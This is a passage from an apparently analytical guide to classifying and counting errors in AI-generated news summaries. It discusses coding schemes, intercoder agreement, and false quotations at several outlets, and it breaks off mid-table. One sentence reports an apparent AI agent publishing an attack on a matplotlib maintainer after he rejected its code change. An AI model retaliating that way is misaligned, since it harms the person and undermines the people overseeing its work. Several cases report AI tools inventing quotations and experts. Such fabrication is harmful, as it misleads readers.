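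Researchers face the same difficulty even when they have the full texts. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*. In the source text, Philips sells more than 250,000 units on Amazon, and the police investigate Philips for a month, then allow it to keep operating. In the summary, Amazon makes record sales, and the police investigate Amazon and order it to stop operating. A coder who only marks the claim about the police order as false doesn't record whether the company, the authority or the order is wrong.

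Peisakhovsky and colleagues recommend describing each error in ordinary language, and newsroom coders should do the same before they choose a category. The Philips summary then has three descriptions, each with one code: the "record" is not in the article, Amazon is the wrong thing, and the order to stop is the wrong action.

Each error should get its own row, even when several occur in one sentence. When a sentence had more than one error, Bai and colleagues fixed the most prominent one first and then looked for others. That makes sense for a program that repairs summaries, but a count of errors made this way could miss the less prominent ones.

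### The Sacramento Bee's merged accounts and wrong weekdays

The Sacramento Bee's sentence, which by CJR's account combined different women's experiences, could also take either of two codes. It could be coded as "wrong person", since it attributes to one woman something that happened to another. "Wrong reference" fits better, because each event may have been correct and the error was using "she" or "the woman" for more than one woman. Bai and colleagues create this type of error for their tests by merging two sentences and giving the actions in both to a single subject, and they class the results as coreference errors.

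In McClatchy's account, it was unclear who had made a statement. That error belongs in the same category, because Pagnoni and colleagues' definition includes references with no clear antecedent. A coder can therefore choose a category without deciding whose account is right. The field for whether the sentence contradicted the original story or was merely unclear should be marked "disputed", because the answer depends on which account is right.

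The mixed-up weekdays in the Bee's evening roundups are classed as wrong times. Counting them is harder because CJR didn't give the number of roundups or the days involved. Until the texts are found, the best option is one record with an unknown number of errors. A coder who finds them should check every story in each roundup, along with its publication date. If one reporter wrote "tomorrow" on Tuesday and another wrote it on Wednesday, the word refers to two different days, and an AI tool that combines their stories has to keep them separate.

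In three of these six cases, the summary got a date or time wrong. That proportion may not be typical of errors in AI summaries, because reporters chose which cases to describe and may have favored wrong dates, which are easy to explain in a sentence.

### Notices that give only "inaccuracy"

Coders should not assume that the tariff summary Bloomberg removed for an "inaccuracy" had a wrong date just because other tariff summaries did. Guessing from the known cases makes the known pattern look stronger than it is.

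When a correction notice doesn't identify the error, the coder should classify it only if the original summary and the article both survive and comparing them reveals the error. Otherwise, the coder should record the case as "unclassifiable". The comparison may reveal more than one error, and the notice won't show which one the editor had in mind. Each error should get its own row, with a note that the coder found it.

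Unclassifiable cases should stay in the total, because leaving them out can distort the percentages. For example, a dataset might have 20 corrected summaries with one error each. Eight have a wrong time, place or amount, four have other types of error, and eight are unclassifiable because the correction notices are vague. Wrong times, places and amounts make up 67 percent of the classifiable errors, but their share of all 20 could range from 40 percent, if none of the unclassifiable errors were of this kind, to 80 percent, if all of them were. With this many vague notices, reporting the range is more honest than reporting only the 67 percent.

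### Articles that change after the summary

A summary that was faithful to one version of an article can contradict a later one, and the newsroom may then have to correct it. Coders should therefore compare a summary with the article as it stood when the AI tool processed it. If the disputed statement conflicts with every surviving version, it is an ordinary error. If it matches an earlier version, coders should label it "outdated", a code outside the six categories because the fault lies in how the newsroom updates its summaries. If it conflicts with the current article and no earlier version survives, they should label it "version unknown" and exclude it from any percentages describing AI models' errors.

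Republished copies are a poor substitute for the original. TTNews also ran the steel story, as *Union Says Ancora Aims to Sell Mills for US Steel Revival*, with a new headline and a subheading about the union's opposition to the Nippon deal. It gives the date US Steel wrote to its shareholders as "March 24", while the other copy has "Monday". These changes would not affect the code for the steel summary, but a similar date change could easily mislead a coder checking a summary that gave the wrong weekday.

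No newsroom seems to have a documented case of correcting an AI summary because the article had changed. This is weak evidence that outdated summaries are rare, because an outdated summary and a faulty one look the same to anyone who has only the latest article. The car tariff summary is worth checking because it appeared above breaking news, which reporters rewrite several times in a day.

### Testing whether two coders agree

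With this many judgement calls, two people should code the cases independently and compare results before discussing them. In the hypothetical example below, they code 20 errors using only three of the categories. The rows show the first coder's choices and the columns show the second's.

| | Time, place or amount | Person or thing | Action or relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, place or amount | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
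| Person or thing | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Action or relation | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

They agree on 9 + 3 + 4 = 16 errors, or 80 percent. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Each coder put half of the errors in the first category and a quarter in each of the others, so two people choosing at random in those proportions would agree 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 37.5 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders got beyond that:

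$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.80-0.375}{1-0.375}=0.68$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The correction for chance matters a lot when one category dominates. Suppose each coder instead labelled 18 of the 20 errors as wrong times, and they never gave the other label to the same error. They would still agree on 16 errors, or 80 percent. But chance agreement would now be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent, and kappa would be −0.11. For the same reason, there is little point in calculating kappa on whether a corrected summary contains an error, since almost every summary in the dataset does.

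A kappa from 20 cases is also imprecise. Its standard error is roughly $\sqrt{p_o(1-p_o)/n}\,/(1-p_e)$, where $n$ is the number of cases. For the table above, the standard error is 0.14, which gives a 95 percent interval from about 0.40 to 0.96. Classifying all of the three dozen or so known Bloomberg corrections would narrow the interval only a little.

For FRANK, Pagnoni and colleagues trained crowd workers, required them to score over 85 percent on a test, and had three of them label each of 4,942 sentences. The workers' agreement on whether a sentence was factual reached a multi-coder kappa of 0.58. Their agreement on the category of error reached only 0.39, even among sentences that all three had marked as wrong. The majority's verdict on whether a sentence was factual closely matched an expert's, with a kappa of 0.86. People can apparently recognise an error much more reliably than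 they can name its type, so small differences between categories in a newsroom dataset don't mean much.

Merging rare categories can help. *FRSUM* (2022) groups errors of reference, linking and grammar as "other" because they were rare. A dataset of a few dozen corrections could do the same in its published totals if the individual records keep the detailed codes. Without those codes, the Sacramento Bee's merged accounts would be recorded only as "other".

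A researcher working alone may want to use an AI model as the second coder. The published results are discouraging, though they come from models that newer ones have since overtaken. Bai and colleagues tested models on 519 texts, about half of which contained a deliberate error. The best general-purpose model, GPT-4o with one worked example, averaged 65 percent accuracy across the categories and identified none of the wrong links. A model they trained for the task averaged 92 percent, but its training and test errors came from the same process. On FRANK's errors, which came from real summaries, the trained model beat GPT-5 by less than a point, 77.2 to 76.5, under a simpler scoring rule. A current model may do much better, but it should have to match a hand-coded sample before the researcher relies on it.

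### Distortions that the notices hardly mention

A summary can mislead even if an editor would find no wrong statement in it. "Eastmere councillors voted to close the Mill Lane library" is accurate, but it leaves out the four who voted against. None of the Bloomberg or Sacramento Bee cases is an omission like this. FRANK has no category for omissions because it checks only the sentences in the summary. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for summaries of conversations, has one, along with a category for changed meaning that every AI judge in its tests had difficulty with. Peisakhovsky and colleagues noticed that AI judges tended to mark missing details as factual errors even when instructed not to. Omissions therefore need their own code so that they aren't counted as other kinds of error.

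Shifted emphasis is also missing from the notices. In *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, Xie and Ni (2026) point out that a financial summary can present the same result as an earnings surprise or as a temporary fluctuation. The article may support every fact in both versions, yet an investor would read the two very differently.

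Lost hedging occurs when a summary turns a possibility or somebody's claim into a fact. Bai and colleagues give the example of changing "The company forecast growth" to "The company grew". They code this as a wrong action, whereas Pagnoni and colleagues list modality (words like "might") among the circumstances. "Wrong action or relation" is the better choice for news because a forecast and a result are different events, but the record should also mark the lost hedge separately. The closest known case in the notices is the tariff summary that Bloomberg removed for lack of attribution, but the BBC's study of AI assistants found that they blurred fact and opinion, according to one of the reports in the OECD monitor.

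Overgeneralization is the loss of a detail that limits a claim. Bai and colleagues give the example of shortening "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue", which can be a different figure if other investors own part of the business. They classify this as a wrong-thing error. The error in the fund summary does not appear to be overgeneralization, because the podcast notes describe two types of fund being swapped rather than a missing qualifier.

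A coding sheet should include all four distortions, even if their columns stay almost empty, because a zero in the omission column at least shows that somebody checked the corrections for omissions.

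## When an AI summary becomes a false quotation

A sentence can pass every check on the coding sheet as a summary and still be wrong as a quotation. Suppose Martin Dale told Eastmere's councillors, "I've been through this budget line by line, and I can't find a way to keep Mill Lane going." An AI tool could fairly summarize this as "Dale said the council could no longer afford the library". If the paper then prints "We can no longer afford the library" as a quotation, it has published something false. The meaning has hardly changed, but readers will take the words in quotation marks to be Dale's own, and he never said them.

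Tobitt's tracker includes four cases from 2026 in which journalists printed AI-written text as somebody's own words. These should not be counted as four AI errors of the same kind, since in one case the tool may have done nothing wrong.

### How a paraphrase gets its quotation marks

A false quotation usually starts when a reporter gives an AI tool a speech, report or blog post, or asks it to find one, and requests a summary or the best quotations. The tool returns a paraphrase, which it may put in quotation marks or call a transcript. If it does neither, the reporter may paste the paraphrase into notes and later mistake it for the speaker's own words. The reporter then copies it into the article, and nobody compares it with the original.

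Asking a language model for exact words doesn't reliably prevent false quotations. The model generates a quotation the same way it generates a summary, one piece of a word at a time. It often reproduces a passage perfectly, but an invented sentence looks the same as a copied one. Cyca (2026), in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, contrasts such models with transcription software, which also makes mistakes but starts from a recording of what the person said.

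### The New York Times and Pierre Poilievre

The Times published its story about Mark Carney on April 14, 2026. A Times spokesperson told Cyca's magazine, The Walrus, that the reporter had used AI "to locate the most recent public remarks by Pierre Poilievre". The reporter had asked for a search rather than a summary. The tool returned links to a video of a speech, along with what it presented as transcribed quotations from it.

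The Times printed a remark about members of Parliament who had left Poilievre's party for Carney's. Poilievre supposedly said in March that if "these turncoats" had any integrity, "they should resign their seats tonight and run in a by-election tomorrow". The Times replaced this with a real quotation from a speech in April, in which he said that when members switch parties, "constituents should be able to petition to throw them out".

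The invented version is ruder and contains a different proposal. In the April speech Poilievre wanted voters to be able to remove a member who switches parties, but in the false quotation he wanted the members to resign at once of their own accord. The remark would have been a poor summary of the speech even without quotation marks.

The remark may have been a better summary of Poilievre's other statements than of the speech. In its note the Times called it a summary of "his views about Canadian politics", which could cover years of statements, while the spokesperson called it a summary of his comments. The Times also conceded, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, that Poilievre did not call the members turncoats "in that speech", which leaves open whether he did so elsewhere.

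Within a day, a reader called Iris replied to the reporter's post on Bluesky, a social network, saying that none of Poilievre's March speeches seemed to contain the remark. The Times corrected the article 16 days later, on May 1. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* reports that the false quotation had also appeared in print by then, on page A7. The spokesperson said the correction was delayed because the reporter didn't use Bluesky regularly. The Times would not tell Cyca which tool the reporter had used. CJR reported that the Times later emailed its freelancers a reminder of its AI rules, although the reporter in this case was its Canada bureau chief.

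### Ars Technica and Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts. In February 2026 he turned down a code change from what appeared to be an AI agent, and the agent's account then published an attack on him. Shambaugh described this on his blog. The technology site Ars Technica wrote a story about it that attributed several quotations to the blog, but the blog didn't contain them. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduces one of them, a prediction that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace".

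Benj Edwards, one of the two reporters, took the blame. In his account, reported in Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, he was working in bed with a fever and asked an experimental tool, based on Anthropic's Claude Code, to extract exact passages from Shambaugh's post. In a part of the statement that Tobitt quotes, Edwards explained that the tool would not process a post describing harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh in his notes and never checked it against the blog.

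If that is right, Edwards hadn't asked ChatGPT for quotations, and it may have given him an accurate paraphrase without presenting it as a quotation.

Shambaugh had another theory, which PC Gamer reported. His blog blocks AI programs that collect text from websites, and he suggested that the tool couldn't read the post and made something up. Techdirt's *Ars Technica Retracts Story Featuring Fake Quotes Made Up By AI* merges the two accounts, saying that the block stopped Claude, and that ChatGPT then invented the quotations. The difference matters a lot for a dataset, because ChatGPT had the source text in Edwards's version, while the tool had no text to work from in Shambaugh's.

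Edwards's version is more likely, because he knew what he had done and Shambaugh was guessing from outside. But Edwards had some reason to prefer the word "paraphrase", since it sounds better than "invention". An archived copy of the article exists, so a researcher could help settle the matter by looking in Shambaugh's post for a passage that each false quotation might be paraphrasing. The post does mention "an AI agent of unknown ownership", which is only loosely related to the blurry line between human and machine.

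Ars removed the story 102 minutes after publishing it. In the retraction notice, reprinted in MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* (2026), the site gave the exact times but explained only that the story "did not meet our standards". Ars Technica admitted two days later, in its *Editor's Note* (2026), that an AI tool had fabricated quotations. A Techdirt reader complained in the comments that Ars should have said what the made-up quotations were.

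Ars dismissed Edwards and changed its rules to bar reporters from using AI to extract or summarize material that they then attribute to a named person, even as a paraphrase. If Edwards had followed such a rule, the quotations would never have ended up in his notes.

### Berlingske's missing article

The Berlingske case involves two separate errors. In May 2026, the newspaper published a story about a report on drinking water by Denmark's official economic advisers. The story included a seven-paragraph section based on an article that the AI tool never received.

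B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026) names the three professors quoted in the story. Information, a rival newspaper, could not find two of them. The third name belongs to a real researcher, but he works at a different university from the one in the story and had never spoken to Berlingske. When asked to summarize experts, the tool had apparently made some up instead of reporting that the article was missing.

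Berlingske also corrected two quotations, one of which contained a much more ordinary error. The economists had written that, "despite uncertainty in both estimates", treating the water would have to become very cheap before it was preferable to a ban, the alternative way of protecting the water. Berlingske's quotation left out the phrase about uncertainty and the opening words that presented the statement as the economists' observation. The rest of the Danish wording is identical.

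This misquotation is a case of lost hedging, and it is better documented than any of Bloomberg's errors because B.T. prints both versions. It also had a source text, the advisers' report, so the case needs two records. The misquotation can go in the main dataset, and the invented professors go in the separate file for tools that ran without a source text. Tobitt attributes both errors to AI but does not describe how the tool handled the report.

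A journalist at Information alerted Berlingske, which suspended the reporter and had an outside consultant examine the reporter's other articles since the start of the year. The consultant found small mistakes in four of them, none connected with AI, and the reporter returned to work in June.

### Peter Vandermeersch's newsletter

Peter Vandermeersch edited the Dutch newspaper NRC and later ran the Irish arm of its owner, Mediahuis. In late 2025 he began a newsletter about journalism. Menno van den Bos, a journalist working for NRC, found quotations he could not verify in 15 of its 53 posts. According to Desmarais (2026), in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes*, there were dozens of them, and seven of the people quoted confirmed that they had never made the statements.

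In *I am admitting my mistake*, Vandermeersch (2026) says that he had AI tools summarize reports and then worked from the summaries. He accepts that he should have presented the words as paraphrases, and adds that some of them reflected his own interpretation.

In CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), one of the people Vandermeersch misquoted disputes that the quotations were even paraphrases. Vandermeersch had attributed quotations, supposedly from an issue of CJR about the future of journalism, to eight experts who didn't appear in it. A tool can't paraphrase people who aren't in the text, so calling these quotations paraphrases understates the error. It is unclear whether the tool had the issue and added the people, or never had the issue.

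The figure of 15 posts in 53, or 28 percent, counts posts rather than quotations, and a quotation that could not be verified is not necessarily false, so the figure is not an error rate. Vandermeersch says he came to use AI less, so the 53 posts probably include some he wrote without it. The rate among posts that relied on AI summaries could therefore be higher.

Vandermeersch has a good explanation for why he fell for the quotations: language models produce "irresistible quotes". A reporter doesn't print everything a tool returns. Suppose it returns ten quotations, nine exact and one invented, and the reporter uses only the liveliest. If the invented one is the liveliest half the time, half the quotations that reach print are false, even though nine out of ten of the tool's quotations were exact. The false quotation attributed to Poilievre was livelier than the real one.

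He had noticed AI-generated quotations in two of his articles months before NRC contacted him, but did not correct them. After NRC's findings, he published his admission, and he and Mediahuis agreed to suspend his fellowship.

### Separating the model's errors from the journalist's

Somebody failed to check in every one of these cases. What the AI tool got wrong varies much more.

| Case | Did the tool have a source text? | The tool's error | The check that would have caught it |
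|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Unclear, though it linked to a speech | Presented a summary as a transcript | Watching the video |
| Ars Technica | Yes, by Edwards's account | Possibly none | Searching the blog post for the words |
| Berlingske, removed section | No | Invented experts and their views | Looking up the professors |
| Berlingske, report quotation | Presumably the report | Apparently dropped a hedge | Searching the report for the words |
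| Vandermeersch | Unclear, and perhaps different from post to post | Invented at least some quotations | Searching each source for the words |

The New York Times case is the clearest example of a model being unfaithful to its source, because the tool itself labelled its summary as Poilievre's words. That label would be an error whatever the source text said. The Ars case is the weakest evidence of an AI error, because Edwards, rather than ChatGPT, may have added the quotation marks.

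A simple way to code such cases is to delete the quotation marks and ask whether the sentence would be faithful as reported speech. The invented Eastmere example passes, so its only error is the quotation marks. If the April speech was the source, the Poilievre remark fails because he didn't call for immediate resignations there, and it should also be coded "not in the article". The quotation from the Danish report fails because it omits the original hedge. Each record should also include a field for who added the quotation marks, with "unknown" allowed, since that will be the right answer for most of Vandermeersch's posts.

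### Common, or easy to catch?

Most of the best-known cases of AI summaries going wrong in news seem to involve false quotations. Such errors may be common, or they may be no more common than wrong dates but more likely to become public, because a misquoted person recognises the error and publishers treat it as serious.

There is some evidence that false quotations are common. Van den Bos found a great many when he went through a whole newsletter. The BBC's tests of AI assistants also found altered quotations, so the problem isn't limited to one careless writer. It also occurs outside newsrooms. NextDraft's *Error Quotes* (2026) relays a New York Times report about a book on AI and truth whose author admitted to "a handful of improperly attributed or synthetic quotes".

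Irony may explain some of the attention these examples received. Edwards covered AI for a living, Vandermeersch had repeatedly warned colleagues about this mistake, and the book was about truth. An AI-written quotation in a routine story about a planning dispute would get far less coverage.

The reviews that followed the scandals, however, found no similar AI errors. Berlingske's consultant did find small unrelated mistakes in the reporter's other work, which suggests a fairly careful search. Ars Technica didn't explain how much of its recent work it had reviewed or whether anyone had compared the quotations with their sources.

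A misquoted person raised the alarm in only one of the four cases, when Shambaugh publicly disowned his quotations. At the Times a reader apparently noticed, at Berlingske a journalist on another newspaper did, and in Vandermeersch's case a journalist noticed and then contacted the people quoted. The CJR writer searched for the remark for some time before concluding that it didn't exist. Misquoted people can't always object, because those who speak in public a lot can't remember everything they have said, and two of the professors Berlingske quoted may not exist.

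False quotations are probably prominent more because anyone can easily check them than because they are frequent, though four famous cases can't settle it. A suspicious reader can search a speech for a phrase without knowing anything about Canadian politics. Publishers also take these errors seriously. The four cases led to one dismissal and two suspensions, though Cyca thinks the Times was too lenient. But a serious offence also gives a writer a reason to keep quiet, as Vandermeersch did.

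Checking randomly chosen articles could show whether false quotations are prominent in the public record because they are common or because they are more likely than other errors to be recorded. Suppose the record held 12 false quotations and three wrong dates, and a team then checked a random sample of AI-assisted articles from the same newsrooms. If the team found 40 false quotations and 10 wrong dates, the ratio would be four to one in both the record and the sample, and false quotations would be prominent because they are common. If it found 10 false quotations and 40 wrong dates, wrong dates would be four times as common in print, and a false quotation would be 16 times as likely as a wrong date to reach the public record.

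The team would also need to check articles from before 2022, since journalists misheard and tidied up quotations before they had chatbots. Only the increase over that earlier error rate could be due to AI. The team would have to leave out private interviews unless the reporters shared their recordings. For speeches, reports and blog posts, software can search the source for the exact words, so a person has to read only the quotations that don't match.

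## Why most errors never become published corrections

Most errors other than false quotations probably leave no public trace, so it is hard to tell whether false quotations are common or just easy to catch. Suppose the Eastmere paper's AI summary says the library will close on June 11, when the article says June 1. For that mistake to reach a researcher's dataset, somebody has to spot it and tell the paper or, if they work there, an editor. The paper then has to publish a notice instead of just changing the date, and the notice has to mention that AI wrote the summary. Finally, the researcher has to find the notice.

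The logging probability is the chance that an error gets all the way through. It is the product of five conditional probabilities:

$$p = P(\text{spotted})\times P(\text{reported}\mid\text{spotted})\times P(\text{corrected}\mid\text{reported})\times P(\text{AI named}\mid\text{corrected})\times P(\text{found}\mid\text{AI named})$$

An error with a 50 percent chance of passing each step would have about a 3 percent chance of being logged. If any step is impossible, the error has no chance of being logged.

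Some formats make it easier to tell that AI wrote the text. Anyone who reads a notice about Bloomberg's bullet points knows that AI wrote them, even if the notice doesn't say so. In an article without an AI label, this may be the hardest of the five steps.

Nobody seems to have measured all five probabilities for AI summaries. There is decent evidence on how newspapers handled complaints before AI, and a handful of AI cases show where the process from error to published correction stops.

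### Spotting the error

People read a summary partly to avoid reading the article, and those who don't read the article can't check the summary against it. Much of the work of catching errors therefore falls to whoever reviews the summary before publication. The Sacramento Bee found that this review can fail even when the reporters who wrote the original story do it.

An experiment on police reports suggests that people who check AI text from memory may miss errors because reading the text can change what they remember. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report of it. The report was accurate for some participants and contained false information for others. The false information made people's memory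 of the incident worse.

This applies only partly to editors. The closest match is a reporter who checks an AI rewrite of the previous day's story without opening the original. An editor with the article open alongside the summary doesn't depend on memory in the same way. Editors are also looking for mistakes, which Spearing and colleagues found helps. They tested two safeguards, actively looking for errors in the report and watching the police body-camera footage, which is roughly equivalent to rereading the article. In their journal abstract, they call the safeguards "largely effective", but in their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), they report only "partial protection".

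Another experiment gives some reason to doubt that the effect is large for news summaries. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 180 people read an article on a subject such as elections in Thailand. Some of them then read an AI summary that included deliberate falsehoods. They reported slightly more false memories than people who had read an honest summary or no summary, but the difference could easily have been chance. Discussing the article with a misleading chatbot had a clearer effect. But each group had only 36 people, and the team tested their memory soon afterwards, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect that takes a day to develop.

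The experiments support rereading the article, but they don't provide a number for the formula because both teams tested what people remembered, not how many errors an editor would catch.

### Maier's study of ten newspapers

The best figures on reporting and correcting errors come from Scott Maier, a journalism scholar at the University of Oregon who spent nearly 20 years as a reporter. His study covered ten US dailies, including the Miami Herald, the Philadelphia Inquirer and the Boulder Daily Camera. According to Slate, researchers clipped 3,600 local, bylined stories from the front page and the metro, business and lifestyle sections, leaving out sports, reviews and opinion. They then sent a questionnaire about each story's accuracy to one of its main sources, a person with firsthand knowledge of the events.

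About 69 percent of the sources replied. They pointed out 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, about half of the stories with a completed questionnaire. The newspapers published corrections for 23 of those stories, or 1.9 percent. No paper corrected more than 4.2 percent of its flawed stories.

Maier wrote in Nieman Reports that only about one in ten sources told the paper about the errors they had found. Many who didn't considered the mistake too small to matter. Others thought a correction would do little good, or feared that the paper would retaliate.

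Complaints rarely led to corrections either. Sources told the newspapers about errors in 130 stories, and the papers corrected four of them, or 3 percent. If those four are among the 23 corrected stories, the papers corrected 19 of the 1,090 stories whose sources hadn't complained, or 1.7 percent. At that rate, they would have corrected about two of the 130 without any complaint. The difference between two and four is too small to show that complaining had any effect.

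One in ten sources complained, and 3 percent of those got a correction, which gives a rate of about 0.3 percent, a sixth of the correction rate that Maier observed. Other readers or the papers' own staff must have prompted most of the 23 corrections. In the formula, "spotted" and "reported" therefore have to mean spotted or reported by anybody, and a survey of one group will underestimate both.

Some retellings describe the 1,220 flawed stories as 1,220 errors. This is an easy mistake because the title of Maier's conference paper, as Slate gives it, refers to "Two Percent of Factual Errors in Newspapers". But the flawed stories had more than two errors each on average. If each of the 23 corrections fixed one error, the papers corrected 23 of 2,615 errors, or less than 1 percent. That lower figure is the better starting point for estimating the probability that an error gets a published correction.

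The study has two other limits. Maier presented it in 2007, long before newsrooms used language models, and readers can now complain to a reporter in public within minutes. Maier also took the sources' word for what was wrong. Some of them were surely mistaken, and editors were right to reject those complaints. Mistaken complaints probably don't explain the low correction rate, though. If half of the 130 complaints had been mistaken, and all four corrections went to valid ones, the papers would still have corrected only 6 percent of the valid complaints. However, most of the errors were minor, such as a wrong age or job title, and an editor might not think such an error deserves a notice.

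Journalists are much more optimistic about how often errors are corrected. Maier cites survey research in which most US newspaper editors and reporters believed that a correction "always" follows a detected error. A researcher who asks a newsroom how often it corrects its AI summaries should expect a similar answer.

### Apple's summaries of BBC headlines

Maier's sources at least knew which company could fix the mistake. The BBC spotted errors in AI summaries of its own news and complained about them, but could not correct them because the summaries belonged to Apple.

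Apple's software can condense several iPhone notifications into one short summary. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* traces the BBC's complaint about these summaries to December 2024. One summary, which carried the BBC's name, falsely claimed that Luigi Mangione, the man arrested over the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. In January, the day before the final of the darts world championship, another summary announced that a player had won the title.

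Willison (2024) understood that a small model on the phone wrote these summaries. If so, the BBC had no copy of what its readers saw unless somebody sent it a screenshot. The errors were in the summaries and not in the BBC's own headlines, so the BBC had nothing to put on its corrections page. There was effectively no chance that it would publish a correction, even though these are some of the best-known errors in AI summaries.

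Apple switched the feature off for news and entertainment apps in January 2025. The BBC asked Apple not to restore it, according to heise online's *AI summaries reactivated*, but Apple did so in September 2025 with the iOS 26 update. People who turn it on for news now see a warning in red that summarization "may change the meaning of the original headlines". Each summary also has a footer, "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*.

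The label at least tells readers whose mistake they are looking at. Readers can also report a bad summary to Apple, according to 9to5Mac. Those reports don't go to the news organisation, which may never learn that anyone complained.

The feature may well have improved. A month after its return, 9to5Mac's reviewer had found no reports of new controversies and couldn't recall seeing an error, compared with about one a week in the older version. That is one person's experience, and the lack of reports is weak evidence because a notification disappears with a swipe. Heise also points out that the software processes only the notification and not the article, a limit that a better model wouldn't remove. AppleInsider cites a headline saying that the comedian Nikki Glaser "killed as host of the Golden Globes", which the software misinterpreted as meaning that someone had killed her, though the article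 would have made the meaning obvious.

### Changing the text without a notice

The Sacramento Bee's error came closer to a published correction than Apple's did. Somebody noticed it and the paper removed the sentence, but McClatchy's Greg Farmer described the change as an edit for clarity, which implied there was no error to correct. Newspapers don't publish a notice every time they clarify a sentence, and almost any misattributed statement can be described as unclear, so editors have a lot of discretion over what counts as a correction. McClatchy had also told its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts", according to CJR. Publishing a correction after that would have been awkward, though there is no evidence that this influenced the decision.

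Politico's argument about Report Builder went further, because it would have exempted a whole product from the newsroom's standards. *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI* (Roush, 2025) reports the journalists' union's complaint that the tool had described Roe v. Wade, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as still law. The tool had also invented lobbying causes for groups that didn't exist. At the arbitration hearing in July 2025, the deputy editor in chief, Joe Schatz, defended holding the tool to a different standard. "I would not publish this as an article because it's not an article," he said, as quoted in MediaPost's *AI Fail*.

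A subscriber who orders a report may be the only person who reads it, so there is no shared page on which to publish a correction and no second reader to spot the mistake. For the same reason, the subscriber has a greater need for the publisher to check the report.

The hearing also covered Live Summaries, which ran on Politico's home page during the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. The union alleged that Politico had "quietly removed" errors from them. The arbitrator found that Politico had not corrected factual errors in the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). Both could be true if editors deleted the mistakes without publishing a notice.

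The arbitrator ruled against Politico on November 26, 2025. He found that the company had broken its contract with the union by launching both tools without the required notice, bargaining or human oversight. Politico's chief executive and its global editor-in-chief told staff in a statement that they respected the decision (Ponsford, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*, 2025). After months of further talks, Politico agreed to shut down Report Builder and not to revive Live Summaries (NewsGuild, *VICTORY*, 2026).

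Most of the detail about the ruling comes from the union that won, and the arbitrator was applying a labour contract rather than a corrections policy. Shutting down a tool prevents new errors, but it doesn't provide a list of past ones to count or show subscribers which of their reports were wrong.

### Notices that leave out the AI

Even a published correction may not explain how the error happened. The best recent evidence comes from fact-checkers, who ought to be better at corrections than almost anyone. *Beyond compliance* (Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John, 2026) examined the websites of 62 members of the European Fact-Checking Standards Network. The network's code requires members to correct every known mistake except typing and grammar errors, and to explain the circumstances of substantial mistakes.

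The researchers found 1,555 corrections published between November 2013 and October 2025. They chose a random sample of 299 for closer study from the 490 published in January 2024 or later.

| What the 299 corrections contained | Share |
|---|---|
| Minor updates, or changes to spelling and style | 78.6% |
| A changed verdict or a change to the method behind it | 18.7% |
| No statement of who was responsible | about 66% |
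| No explanation of the cause | 37.5% |

Only two of the 299 corrections named a journalist as responsible. Fewer than half gave both the wrong and the right information, the minimum a researcher needs to classify an error.

These figures probably make fact-checkers look more evasive than they are. When an organisation adds a new statistic to an old article, nobody is to blame and there may be no cause to explain. A more useful figure would be how many of the 56 substantial corrections left out the cause.

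Newspapers did worse in a similar but much older study. The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error* (2007) describes Michael Bugeja and Jane Peterson's study of 600 corrections from 70 newspapers. Only 30 percent of the notices specified when the error had happened, and very few described how. A notice that doesn't describe how an error happened can't identify AI as the cause.

Neither team counted notices in which newsrooms blamed software. Brautović and colleagues had their coders record the responsible party as an organisation, a journalist, an external source or "unclear", so an error blamed on a chatbot would have been hard to classify. Future studies of corrections could easily add an option for software.

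The New York Times named AI in its note about the false Poilievre quotation, but Farmer's reply about the Sacramento Bee didn't mention the AI tool. Even if the Bee had printed his explanation under the article, a researcher searching for AI errors would have missed it. Editors may leave AI out because they are embarrassed, or because they don't know whether it caused the error. For example, an editor who fixes a wrong date in a heavily edited draft may not know whether the reporter or the software put it there.

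Even when a newsroom publishes a correction notice, the researcher still has to find it. Of the 62 fact-checkers, 37 kept their correction policies and lists under headings such as "methodology" or "about us", and only 20 used an obvious heading like "Corrections". Brautović and colleagues relied on Google Translate for many of the websites. They had a fixed list of organisations to visit, but nobody has such a list for newsrooms that publish AI summaries. Archived versions of articles can reveal some changes made without a notice, but these changes belong in a separate count.

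### How the losses change the mix of errors

A correction log that captures only a small share of errors can still show which kinds are most common. If every kind of error had a 2 percent chance of being logged, the proportions in the log would be right, apart from random variation. The log becomes misleading when some kinds of error are more likely to be logged than others.

Suppose a newsroom's AI summaries contain 100 wrong dates and 100 cases of misleading emphasis. The percentages below are invented.

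| Kind of error | Errors made | Logging probability | Expected in the log | Share of the log |
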